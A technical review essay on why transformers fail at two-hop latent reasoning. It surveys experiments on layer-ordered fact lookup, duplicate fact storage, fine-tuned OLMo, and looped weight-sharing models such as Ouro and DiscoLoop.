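A second task supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, such as by age, it also succeeded on isolated facts. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so both can happen in the lower layers. The model's trouble with isolated facts in two-hop questions therefore seems to come from having to look them up in later layers. The second copy is still an inference from where the lookup happens and which questions fail, because Wang and colleagues did not find the copy in the weights.

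### Which of the two facts causes the failure?

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates the two hops. It trains another 8-layer model for 3.5 million steps on the same kind of data (2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, of which 2,000 are isolated). The test questions fall into four groups.

| Test set | First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | Reaches 100% |
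| OI | Isolated | Practised | Over 80%, later in training |
| IO | Practised | Isolated | Near zero |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Near zero |

When the model had seen a fact only on its own, it could thus use it as a first hop but not as a second hop. Ye and colleagues, who devised this division, found the same asymmetry. They then removed certain facts from the second position of all training questions but left them in the first. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts as second hops, while other questions were unaffected. Practice using a fact as a first hop therefore did not teach these models to use it as a second hop. They also found that the more often a fact had served as a second hop in training, the sooner the model could use it in that position in new questions.

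*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used a test called entity patching to check that the first hop was sound. In the running example, the test takes a question about the spouse of the performer of Imagine and replaces the layer 5 vector at "performer" with the vector from a different single fact with the same answer, such as the author of *In His Own Write*, a book by Lennon. It also replaces the vector at "spouse" with one from a question with a different answer, so that the model cannot succeed by reading out an answer already computed there.

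Early in training, the model rarely gave the right answer after such a swap. The success rate rose first for vectors taken from practised facts, along with accuracy on the II questions. It rose later for vectors from isolated facts, along with accuracy on the OI questions. By the end, the model represented Lennon in much the same way whichever fact led to him, and the upper layers could use the result. By elimination, the failures on IO and OO come from the second lookup.

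### What the upper layers learn from single facts

When the input names Lennon, the lower layers can find Ono themselves, which leaves the upper layers only the job of turning her into an output. To test whether this happens, the researchers fitted one matrix W that predicts the vector at the top of the network from the vector at the same position in a lower layer:

h_top ≈ W h_l

The fit was almost perfect from layer 5 upwards for single facts. For two-hop questions, it was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually in higher layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* concludes that the upper layers act as a nearly linear converter for single facts but must carry out reasoning for two-hop questions.

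The single-fact half of this result is good evidence that the answer is already present by layer 5, and it agrees with the paper's attention-blocking experiment, in which the upper layers did not need access to the subject. The two-hop half is less informative. At layer 5, the vector at the second relation does not yet contain the bridge, which is at another position, so no function of that vector alone, linear or nonlinear, could produce the answer. The poor fit therefore confirms that the bridge arrives later, but it is not evidence about what kind of computation follows.

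The researchers ran a stronger test by repairing the model. After ordinary training, they collected the layer 5 vectors that represented entities and relations in two-hop training questions. They combined these into inputs for the isolated facts, such as the vector for Lennon with the vector for "spouse", fed them directly into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the right answer. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's existing abilities. Accuracy on the IO and OO questions rose substantially after fewer than 8,000 steps, although the training included no two-hop questions containing isolated facts.

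In a variant, they fed the ordinary input vectors of written names into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers on all the facts. This raised accuracy on IO questions to nearly 100%. An upper-layer copy of a fact learned from written names can therefore be used for the second hop, at least when the first fact is practised. But accuracy on OI questions fell to about 6%, and accuracy on OO questions was only about 4%. The extra training probably shifted the upper layers towards the format of input vectors, so that bridges from isolated first-hop facts no longer matched. When the researchers instead trained the two halves of the network separately on single facts, accuracy was 25% on OI questions and 15% on OO questions.

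The paper attributes the original failure to upper layers that convert answers instead of reasoning, not to missing knowledge. The repair is weak evidence for that distinction because it trained the upper layers on the same facts that the test questions required. It would also have worked if those layers had simply lacked the facts. A better test would teach the upper layers half of the isolated facts and ask about the other half. The model should succeed on the untaught half only if the training taught a general skill rather than filling in individual facts.

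### Placing single facts where the second hop needs them

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, report something close to that test. They changed only the training data of an 8-layer model, using a smaller network of 200 entities and 20 relations. Each single fact appeared both in its usual form and with a meaningless placeholder token that moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The model learned to answer all the two-hop questions about isolated facts, whereas accuracy stayed near zero without the added examples.

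When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the model improved only partly, and in a larger version of the data set this partial exposure was not enough. This suggests that the model needs each fact in the right place, not just a general skill. But position alone was not sufficient, because the isolated facts remained unusable unless the practised facts also appeared in the new format. Removing all two-hop questions from training made the model fail even on practised facts.

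Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to the second-hop computation. This would make sense if the upper layers had learned those facts from two-hop questions and could already supply them in the new format. The simplest solution would then be to process every fact in that format in the upper layers, so the isolated facts would end up stored there too. This is a conjecture, because they did not examine where the model stored the facts. The result still weakens the claim that a fact must be used in a two-hop question before it can serve as a second hop, since a suitable single-fact sentence can be enough once the model has learned to chain other facts.

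They also tried training on Lin and colleagues' identity examples, which teach the model to map an entity to itself, without any two-hop questions. The examples produced no generalisation in this more complex setting.

### Counting copies in bits

A model that stores every fact twice should need about twice as much memory. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, EleutherAI, 2025) uses this prediction to look for second copies without reading the model's internal vectors. It relies on an earlier finding by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that a fully trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

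The method needs facts whose information content is known exactly. Johnston and colleagues therefore invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people and linked each of them at random to others through 17 relations, such as mother or boss. Choosing one person out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the relations of one person take about 169 bits. The person's name takes another 39 or so, because it is one of 400 billion possible combinations. For N people, with V possible answers to each of R relations, and N₀ possible names, the total is

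E = N log₂ N₀ + c · N · R · log₂ V

where c is the number of times the model has to store each fact. It is 1 if the model can reuse one copy, 2 if it needs separate copies for the two hops, and R if it memorises every two-hop answer separately. The table works this out for 1,000 people, leaving out four further properties, such as employer, that were also in the data.

| Method of answering | Bits needed | Parameters needed at 2 bits each | Unseen questions it can answer |
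|---|---|---|---|
| One reusable copy of each fact | 208,000 | 104,000 | Any that combine known facts |
| Separate copies for each hop | 377,000 | 189,000 | Those whose facts have each appeared in the right hop |
| Every answer memorised | 2,920,000 | 1,460,000 | None |

Johnston and colleagues used the errors of models too small to learn everything to calculate how much each model had stored. They subtracted the model's remaining uncertainty about the answers, in bits, from E. For a given error rate, the result depends on the assumption about c. The most credible assumption is the one that puts models of many sizes near the known limit on stored information per parameter.

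The models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and most had four layers. When they answered two-hop questions directly, the assumption that they stored two copies of the facts fitted the results far better than the alternatives. When they wrote out the intermediate person, the results fitted a single copy. The layer-order argument predicts both results.

The measurement is not precise enough to establish that the models store exactly two copies of each fact. On single-fact questions, the models in this study held only about 1.6 bits per parameter, while the two-hop models came close to 2 at their best, assuming two copies. If the real limit for the two-hop models was also 1.6, they would have had room for only about 1.6 copies of each fact, which would be compatible with partial sharing between the hops. The curves also bend in ways the theory does not predict, and the results for 12-layer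 models were less consistent.

The tests on held-out questions support separate storage more directly. Johnston and colleagues removed seven kinds of element from the two-hop training questions, including particular people, relations and individual facts, but always kept the single facts. The models could answer new combinations only if each fact had appeared in the required hop during training. This requirement is stricter than in the table of four test sets, where an isolated fact could eventually serve as a first hop. The difference may arise because Johnston and colleagues' models were much smaller and close to their capacity, or because of the length of training, since the OI questions were the last to improve.

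Supervised probes, simple classifiers trained to recover the intermediate person from internal vectors, did no better on the models that generalised than on those that memorised. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that the bridge entity was clearly represented. It does not refute the existence of two copies, but the remaining evidence for them is how much the models could store and which questions they could answer.

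Some very small models never reached the two-lookup solution. Their training data had only 4 relations per person and ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question, and they used up their capacity memorising two-hop answers. To learn the single facts, they would first have had to forget some of those answers and do worse for a time, so they remained stuck with memorisation, which takes more capacity.

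### How much training does a longer chain need?

Besides extra copies of facts, latent reasoning needs more training questions as the number of hops grows. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. The larger data set had 500 entities and 20 relations, and the smaller had 250 and 10. Every fact appeared in the training text. The table gives the smallest number of training questions they tried that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%, as a multiple of the two-hop number.

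| Hops | Smaller data set | Larger data set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1× | 1× |
| 3 | 5× | 10× |
| 4 | 20× | 100× |

In the larger data set, the model needed 20,000 questions for two hops and 2 million for four. With half as many four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3%. The number of possible questions grows even faster, from 40,000 to 16 million, so the share needed fell from a half to an eighth.

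Yao and colleagues attribute most of the extra data requirement to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the amount of data that two-hop questions required. Teaching short chains before long ones also reduced the data needed for four hops, from 100× to 5×. Mixing short and long chains from the start helped much less.

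These results agree with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. In a model trained on four-hop questions, changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second had its effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in still higher layers. Yao and colleagues also prove that depth must grow with the number of hops k in the worst case, if attention does not depend on which entity the question names:

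L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, p the numerical precision in bits, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. The bound shows that more hops eventually require more layers, but it is of little use as a practical limit. With 16-bit numbers, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, it would not require a second layer until a question had more than a million hops.

However, the data requirement does not directly measure the burden of duplication. The entities are arranged in five levels, each question starts at the bottom, and each hop moves up one level, so the model never has to use the same fact at two different hops. The number of copies would also grow at most in proportion to the number of hops, much more slowly than the data requirement. Most of the extra data seems to have gone into learning to chain lookups at all. Yao and colleagues saw the same growth when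 they started from pretrained GPT-2 models and in models with up to 770 million parameters.

### Early and late copies in a pretrained model

A pretrained model can acquire a copy of a fact in its later layers without practising that fact in two-hop questions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught new facts to OLMo 7B, an open model with 32 layers. In one set, the new fact was the first hop. The model learned that an invented person lives in Tokyo, then had to name the language spoken in that person's city. In the other set, the new fact was the second hop. The model learned that an invented person is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city where the Sensō-ji temple is.

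Each set had 20 people and 20 cities. Feng and colleagues ranked the correct answer among the 20 candidates by probability. A rank of 0 is perfect, and about 9.5 is chance. They either froze some layers during fine-tuning, or trained all layers and then restored some to their original weights.

| Treatment | New first-hop fact: direct question | New first-hop fact: two-hop question | New second-hop fact: direct question | New second-hop fact: two-hop question |
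|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 layers frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 layers frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24 layers reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 layers reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| No training | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Either group of layers could learn a fact well enough to answer direct questions. But using the fact as a first hop required the early copy, and using it as a second hop required the late copy. Forcing the new mayors into the last 8 layers even improved the two-hop score from 1.80 to 0.50 (lower is better), presumably because the late layers then had to learn the whole fact.

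The reset experiment is the most direct evidence on reuse, because ordinary fine-tuning could have stored the facts in any layer. After Feng and colleagues erased what the last 8 layers had learned, the model still named the mayor of Tokyo almost perfectly when asked directly, but did poorly when it had to infer the city. Erasing what the first 24 layers had learned hardly affected the two-hop question. So the second hop relied almost entirely on late-layer weights that the direct question did not need. This is the clearest evidence in a pretrained model for separate copies, and it would explain why edits to early layers so often fail to affect the second hop.

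The separation is incomplete. Direct questions can evidently use the late copy too, since the direct score for mayors was still 0.95 when only the late layers retained the fact. The late copy may therefore be a normal part of single-fact recall that the second hop shares, and the early copy may be an additional route that only a written name can trigger.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) transplants selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one, and its results suggest the same conclusion. It identifies enrichment at the entity's name and recall at the final position as two routes to a newly learned fact. Either route was sufficient for some facts, while others needed both.

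Feng and colleagues also studied how a model learns to use a fact in a second hop. They assigned a random animal to each city and invented two verbs, one linking people to cities and the other linking people to animals. If a person "dax" Tokyo, for example, the second verb linked that person to Tokyo's animal, the tiger. No training sentence linked a city directly to its animal. After learning both kinds of sentence for 80 people, the model could often infer new people's animals from their cities. It did much worse if it had learned all the animals before the cities. They suggest that a conclusion teaches a model to chain facts only if the model already knows the fact that the conclusion depends on, and that otherwise the model can only memorise the conclusion.

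To locate what the model had learned, the researchers took the change in its weights from the stage in which it learned the animals and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 for a control. The weight change therefore contained a link from cities to animals that did not depend on the person. Training can create a second-hop link even when the corresponding single fact never appears in the data.

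### Do the small models predict what pretrained models do?

The layer-order constraint applies to any standard transformer. The finding that later layers can supply a fact only if it has served as a second hop in training generalizes less well. OLMo learned the new mayors from single sentences and could use them in two-hop questions, whereas Wang and colleagues' models still failed to do so with isolated facts after 2 million steps.

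Differences in the training data probably explain much of this. In the symbolic data sets, each single fact has one fixed form that begins with its subject's name. Ordinary text also states facts about people without naming them at that point, as in "the singer's wife, Yoko Ono". To predict "Yoko Ono" there, a model has to infer that the singer is Lennon, and this gives its upper layers some training on the fact. The experiment by Venuto and Venuto makes it plausible that, once a model has had this training on some facts, the right kind of sentence can make other facts available through the same mechanism.

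On the other hand, chains are much denser in the synthetic data than in typical sets of real questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* finds that models need about 5.4 two-hop training questions per fact to generalise to new combinations of practised facts. The graph behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set based on Wikipedia, has about 0.5 per fact. This suggests that pretrained models may get enough practice with prominent facts and too little with obscure ones. It does not show that they get too little overall, because pretraining text contains far more than such question sets.

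Late copies are harder to establish for pretrained facts than for newly taught ones. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths in Llama and Qwen that are the kind of redundancy a second hop would need, but the models may not use them in an ordinary run. Feng and colleagues showed that a model uses its late copies, but they showed this only for small sets of facts added by fine-tuning. The effects were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, especially when the new fact was the second hop, and they depended on the learning rate.

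Where the second hop begins may also differ between models. Shi found that inserting the bridge at the end of its description failed in the late layers of Qwen models, even though those layers might hold a copy of the fact. In Qwen 2.5 7B, attention continued to carry the bridge to later parts of the prompt until about layer 24 of 28. A late copy of the fact can therefore help at the final position only if the bridge is available early enough for attention to carry it there. Pretrained models probably lack the small models' clean division at layer 5, because reading the bridge and retrieving the answer overlap across many of their layers.

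A late copy of a fact is not always enough for two-hop reasoning. If fine-tuning spreads facts across the network as it did in OLMo, the models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented chains of facts should also have had late copies, yet they failed to chain the facts. A copy is useful only if the model's internal representation of the bridge entity can activate it, which may be easier for the famous cities in the OLMo experiment than for newly invented people.

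## Does sharing weights between layers restore the second hop?

If models fail two-hop questions because the layers that run after the bridge appears don't store the second fact, running the earlier layers again should help. Back-patching and back attention do something like this to already trained models. A looped transformer is trained from the start to apply the same block of layers two or more times. Comparing it with an ordinary transformer therefore tests whether separate weights for the two hops cause the failures.

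### Two passes through the same layers

An ordinary eight-layer transformer has eight sets of weights and uses each once. A looped one might have four sets and use each twice. If H⁰ stands for the input vectors of all the tokens and f for the block of four layers, then

H¹ = f(H⁰), H² = f(H¹)

and the model makes its prediction from H².

If the question has the order "Imagine, performer, spouse", as in most of the small-model experiments, the block combines "Imagine" with "performer" in the first pass, and the vector at "performer" comes to represent Lennon. By then, few layers of that pass remain for finding his spouse. In the second pass, all the vectors enter the bottom of the block again, so the vector at "performer" takes the place of a written "John Lennon" in the single fact "John Lennon, spouse". The layers that complete that fact can then use it to produce "Yoko Ono" at "spouse".

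Layer order is no longer an obstacle, because every enrichment layer runs again after the bridge appears. A format mismatch could still be an obstacle, because the block learned Lennon's marriage from his written name, but in the second pass it receives a vector it produced itself. Training with shared weights should push the two towards a common format, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this or prevent the model from memorising two-hop answers.

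### Second hops the model never practised

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* ties the top four layers of its eight-layer model to the bottom four. This leaves the amount of computation unchanged and halves the number of distinct layers. The standard model had stayed near zero whenever the second fact was isolated, meaning that it had appeared in training only on its own. The looped models gave these results:

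| Looped model and data | II: both facts practised | OI: first fact isolated | IO: second fact isolated | OO: both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbolic | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama-style, symbolic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, natural language | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, natural language | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The natural-language data come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real facts. The researchers selected 100 well-connected people and their neighbours, about 15,000 entities in all, to provide enough two-hop training questions per fact. The table contains only looped models, so it doesn't show how much looping added for the Llama-style design or the real facts.

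The 0.84 is also uncertain, because an appendix reports about 80% on OI and 60% on OO for the shared model and doesn't explain the difference. Deeper looped models did better in another experiment, so the table may describe a larger model.

Accuracy on OO is lower than one would expect from the other columns. If isolated first and second facts caused errors independently, the Llama-style symbolic model would score about 0.99 × 0.83 = 0.82. It scored 0.54, and the other three models fell about 0.1 short of their own predictions. An isolated first fact may produce a slightly unusual vector for the bridge, from which the model can recall a well-practised second fact but not an isolated one.

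The researchers also measured whether looping made the formats more similar. At the end of the fourth layer, the cosine similarity between the internal bridge and the entity's own input vector was 0.68 with looping and 0.35 without. One layer later, the bridge's similarity to a written name that had gone through only the first layer was 0.81 with looping and about zero without.

The second comparison is less striking than it looks, because layers 1 and 5 share weights in the looped model but not in the standard one. A layer may also add a common component to every vector it processes, which would make the vectors of unrelated entities look alike. Measuring the similarity between mismatched entities would show how much of the 0.81 is specific to the bridge.

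The relation's similarity to its own input vector, by contrast, was lower with looping (0.31) than without (0.41), but in the looped model it rose to 0.85 after the next layer. A close match to the input vector may therefore be unnecessary, as long as the next layer can make the two formats similar.

### Earlier and later tests

Wang and colleagues tried the same kind of sharing in 2024, between the first four and last four layers of their model. The model began to answer questions made entirely from isolated facts, but took much longer than it did with practised facts. They show the result as a curve in an appendix and give no final number.

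Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this more systematically on data of the same design and size, training a four-layer block with one, two, four or eight passes. With one pass, the model never correctly answered questions in which both facts were isolated. It learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, never learned to answer them, however long it trained. The bridge from isolated facts could be read with the logit lens in that model too, so the failure was again in the second hop.

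### When the facts are available but the format is wrong

Looping worked much less well for Fu and colleagues. They generated two separate networks of 500 entities and 5,000 facts each. The model trained on all the facts from both, but on two-hop questions only from the first. After training with two passes through its layers, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first network and 8.3% about the second.

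The second network is a harder test than the OO questions. In the other studies, the isolated facts make up 5% of a single network, so Lennon may have served as a bridge many times even if no training question used his marriage as a second hop. In the second network, no entity had served as a bridge. The training data also had only 2 two-hop questions per practised fact, compared with 7.2 in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*.

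After a single pass, the model could already recall each fact on its own, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. It had also identified the bridge entity, but the vector it used only weakly resembled the entity's input vector. The resemblance was no closer than in the standard model of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, so sharing weights evidently does not always align the formats.

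Fu and colleagues then changed the vector h at the first relation between the two passes, without retraining the model. They took the word that the model itself scored highest there and mixed in its input vector e, scaled to a standard size:

h ← (1 − α)h + αe

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second network rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α near 0.5, accuracy on both networks approached 100%. The intervention added no facts or passes, and the model had already identified the entity, so the improvement must come from the format of the bridge. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can store both facts, run the right weights at the right time and still fail because its representation of the bridge isn't similar enough to that of a name.

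Their architecture, DiscoLoop, builds the correction into every run. Between passes, it adds an average of all the words' input vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. It reached near-perfect accuracy on both networks. With facts and questions in simple English, it scored around 95% on the second network, where the plain looped model failed. This held for both word orders, including questions like "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?", which name the relations in the same order as the running example.

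### Extra depth or shared weights?

A second pass gives the model more computation as well as access to the same weights. Three studies help separate these two effects by comparing a model that makes two passes with one that uses each layer once.

| Looped model | Comparison model | Computation | Layer weights | Looped accuracy, both facts isolated | Comparison accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
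| Kohli and colleagues | 4 layers | Half | Equal | Well above zero | Zero |
| Kohli and colleagues | 8 layers | Equal | Double | Well above zero | Zero |
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, GPT-style | 8 layers | Equal | Double | 84% | Near zero |
| Fu and colleagues, second network | Two separate copies of the block | Equal | Double | 8.3% | About zero |

Extra depth alone therefore doesn't restore the second hop in these settings. Having fewer weights could matter, because it leaves less room to memorise answers, but the four-layer model had just as few and also failed. An ordinary transformer can't match a looped one in both computation and number of weights, because it uses each weight only once per token and so needs more weights to do more computation.

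Sharing weights both gives the second hop access to the facts and pushes the bridge towards the format of a name. The untied variants in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* partly separate these effects, because they train the upper layers on all the single facts without sharing weights. They did well on IO, so most of the gain there may come from having the facts in the upper layers. On OO, they reached at most 15%, compared with 60% for the shared model in the same appendix. Sharing weights seems to matter most when the first fact is isolated as well.

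Sharing weights isn't the only solution. The ordinary eight-layer model that Venuto and Venuto trained learned to answer every question about isolated facts after a change to its training data.

Depth helps once the weights are shared. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a looped model with two distinct layers, each used twice, was unstable and reached only about 10% on OO, while deeper looped models learned faster and generalised better. But the deeper models also had more weights. Kohli and colleagues' comparison of two and four passes isolates the effect of depth better, because only the number of passes changed.

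They also varied the number of passes after training, using a smaller network of 2,000 facts and much longer chains. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops. Given more passes at test time, it answered questions with up to 24 hops, although too many passes made its answers worse. The extra passes added no weights, so the model must have applied its existing weights to the additional steps.

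But 16 hops in eight passes averages two hops per pass. A block that does two lookups in succession might store some facts twice, in its lower and upper layers. It might also work on different parts of the chain in parallel. So although a looped model reuses its weights, it doesn't necessarily store each fact only once.

### Looped language models at scale

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and make four passes through their layers. On most benchmarks, they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The ordinary models had different training data, so Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with small models.

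Looping did not increase how much a model could memorise, since models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without it. It did help them combine facts. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a six-layer block on three-hop questions and tested it on new ones. The block needed fewer training questions when it was run for more passes.

Four passes through the six layers did better than an ordinary 24-layer model, which uses the same amount of computation. Two passes, with half the computation, did worse than the 24-layer model after training on 100,000 questions but better after 120,000. Zhu and colleagues caution that with 120,000 questions the 24-layer model did no better than an ordinary six-layer one, which may reflect chance or poor tuning.

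We can learn little from this result about reusing stored facts, because the data have the five-level design described earlier, which never requires a second copy of a fact. The benefit must come from something else, perhaps from having to learn the lookup procedure only once. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that sharing weights leaves fewer possible solutions to search through during training.

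Their arithmetic task comes closer to testing reuse, because each step uses the same rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying modulo 23. The table gives accuracy on the hardest expressions, which have 24 operations. All four models do the same amount of computation.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 layers, one pass | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, two passes | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, four passes | 92.2% |
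| 2 layers, six passes | 78.0% |

The large differences at equal compute favour sharing, but not every amount of sharing helped. Two passes through six layers did no better than 12 separate layers. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a smaller advantage in language models built from a four-layer block. On basic reasoning tasks, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, and the rise was 1.19 times as steep when the depth came from extra passes through the block as when it came from new layers.

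Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, read the predictions of two Ouro models after different passes. The prompts listed which person had which box and which colour was in each box, then asked either a single-fact question or a two-hop question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" After the first pass, both models answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 58.3% after the first pass to 93.8% after the third in the smaller model, and from 65.3% to 99.5% in the larger.

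Mu and Wang then copied the attention queries at the final position in the third pass into the same layers and heads in the first. A query is the vector that determines which earlier positions an attention head reads. Among the questions that the first pass got wrong and the third got right, the copied queries corrected 89.8% in the smaller model and 96.9% in the larger. Queries from other questions corrected 21% to 24%, about what guessing would achieve. So the weights could already do the second lookup in the first pass, given the right queries.

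The queries seem to carry information about the bridge. When Mu and Wang moved them into a new prompt from an original prompt in which Bob had a different box, the model most often gave the colour that this other box had in the new prompt (45% and 48% of cases). It gave the colour from the original prompt in only 13% and 8% of cases. In the larger model, however, 35% of answers matched the line where the original answer had stood, so some of the information may have been about position.

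This is good evidence that a large looped model can reuse its attention mechanism for a second lookup, but the facts came from the prompt rather than the MLP layers. On more natural questions, the repair was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one. Similar transfers between layers of two ordinary models had little effect. Those transfers spanned at most 16 layers, compared with 48 in the smaller Ouro model, so Mu and Wang do not attribute the difference to looping.

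### From looped models to ordinary ones

In the small models, reusing weights can be enough to produce a second hop that ordinary training doesn't. An ordinary pretrained model may solve the same problem differently. OLMo, for example, used late copies of newly taught facts that it did not need for answering direct questions. Such copies could do the same job as shared weights, but a looped model's success doesn't show whether a model like Llama has them or how often it uses them.

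Sharing weights may also leave some of the problems with new and edited facts unsolved. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) warns that a weight-sharing transformer that has learned to chain its training facts may not extend this ability to new facts as expected. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) concludes that repeated access to shared weights makes delayed generalisation possible, but that the spread of edits depends on an addressable memory, whose entries a model can look up individually. This fits the results on format. Even if a looped model stores Lennon's marriage only once, an edit triggered by his written name will affect the second pass only if the internal bridge resembles that name.

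Fu and colleagues propose adding loops to an ordinary pretrained model and continuing its training. The model would have learned its facts before its layers shared weights. If it soon answered two-hop questions that it had previously failed, without seeing the facts again, that would suggest that its lower layers already held what the second hop needed. The experiment would need a control in which the same model is trained for equally long without loops.
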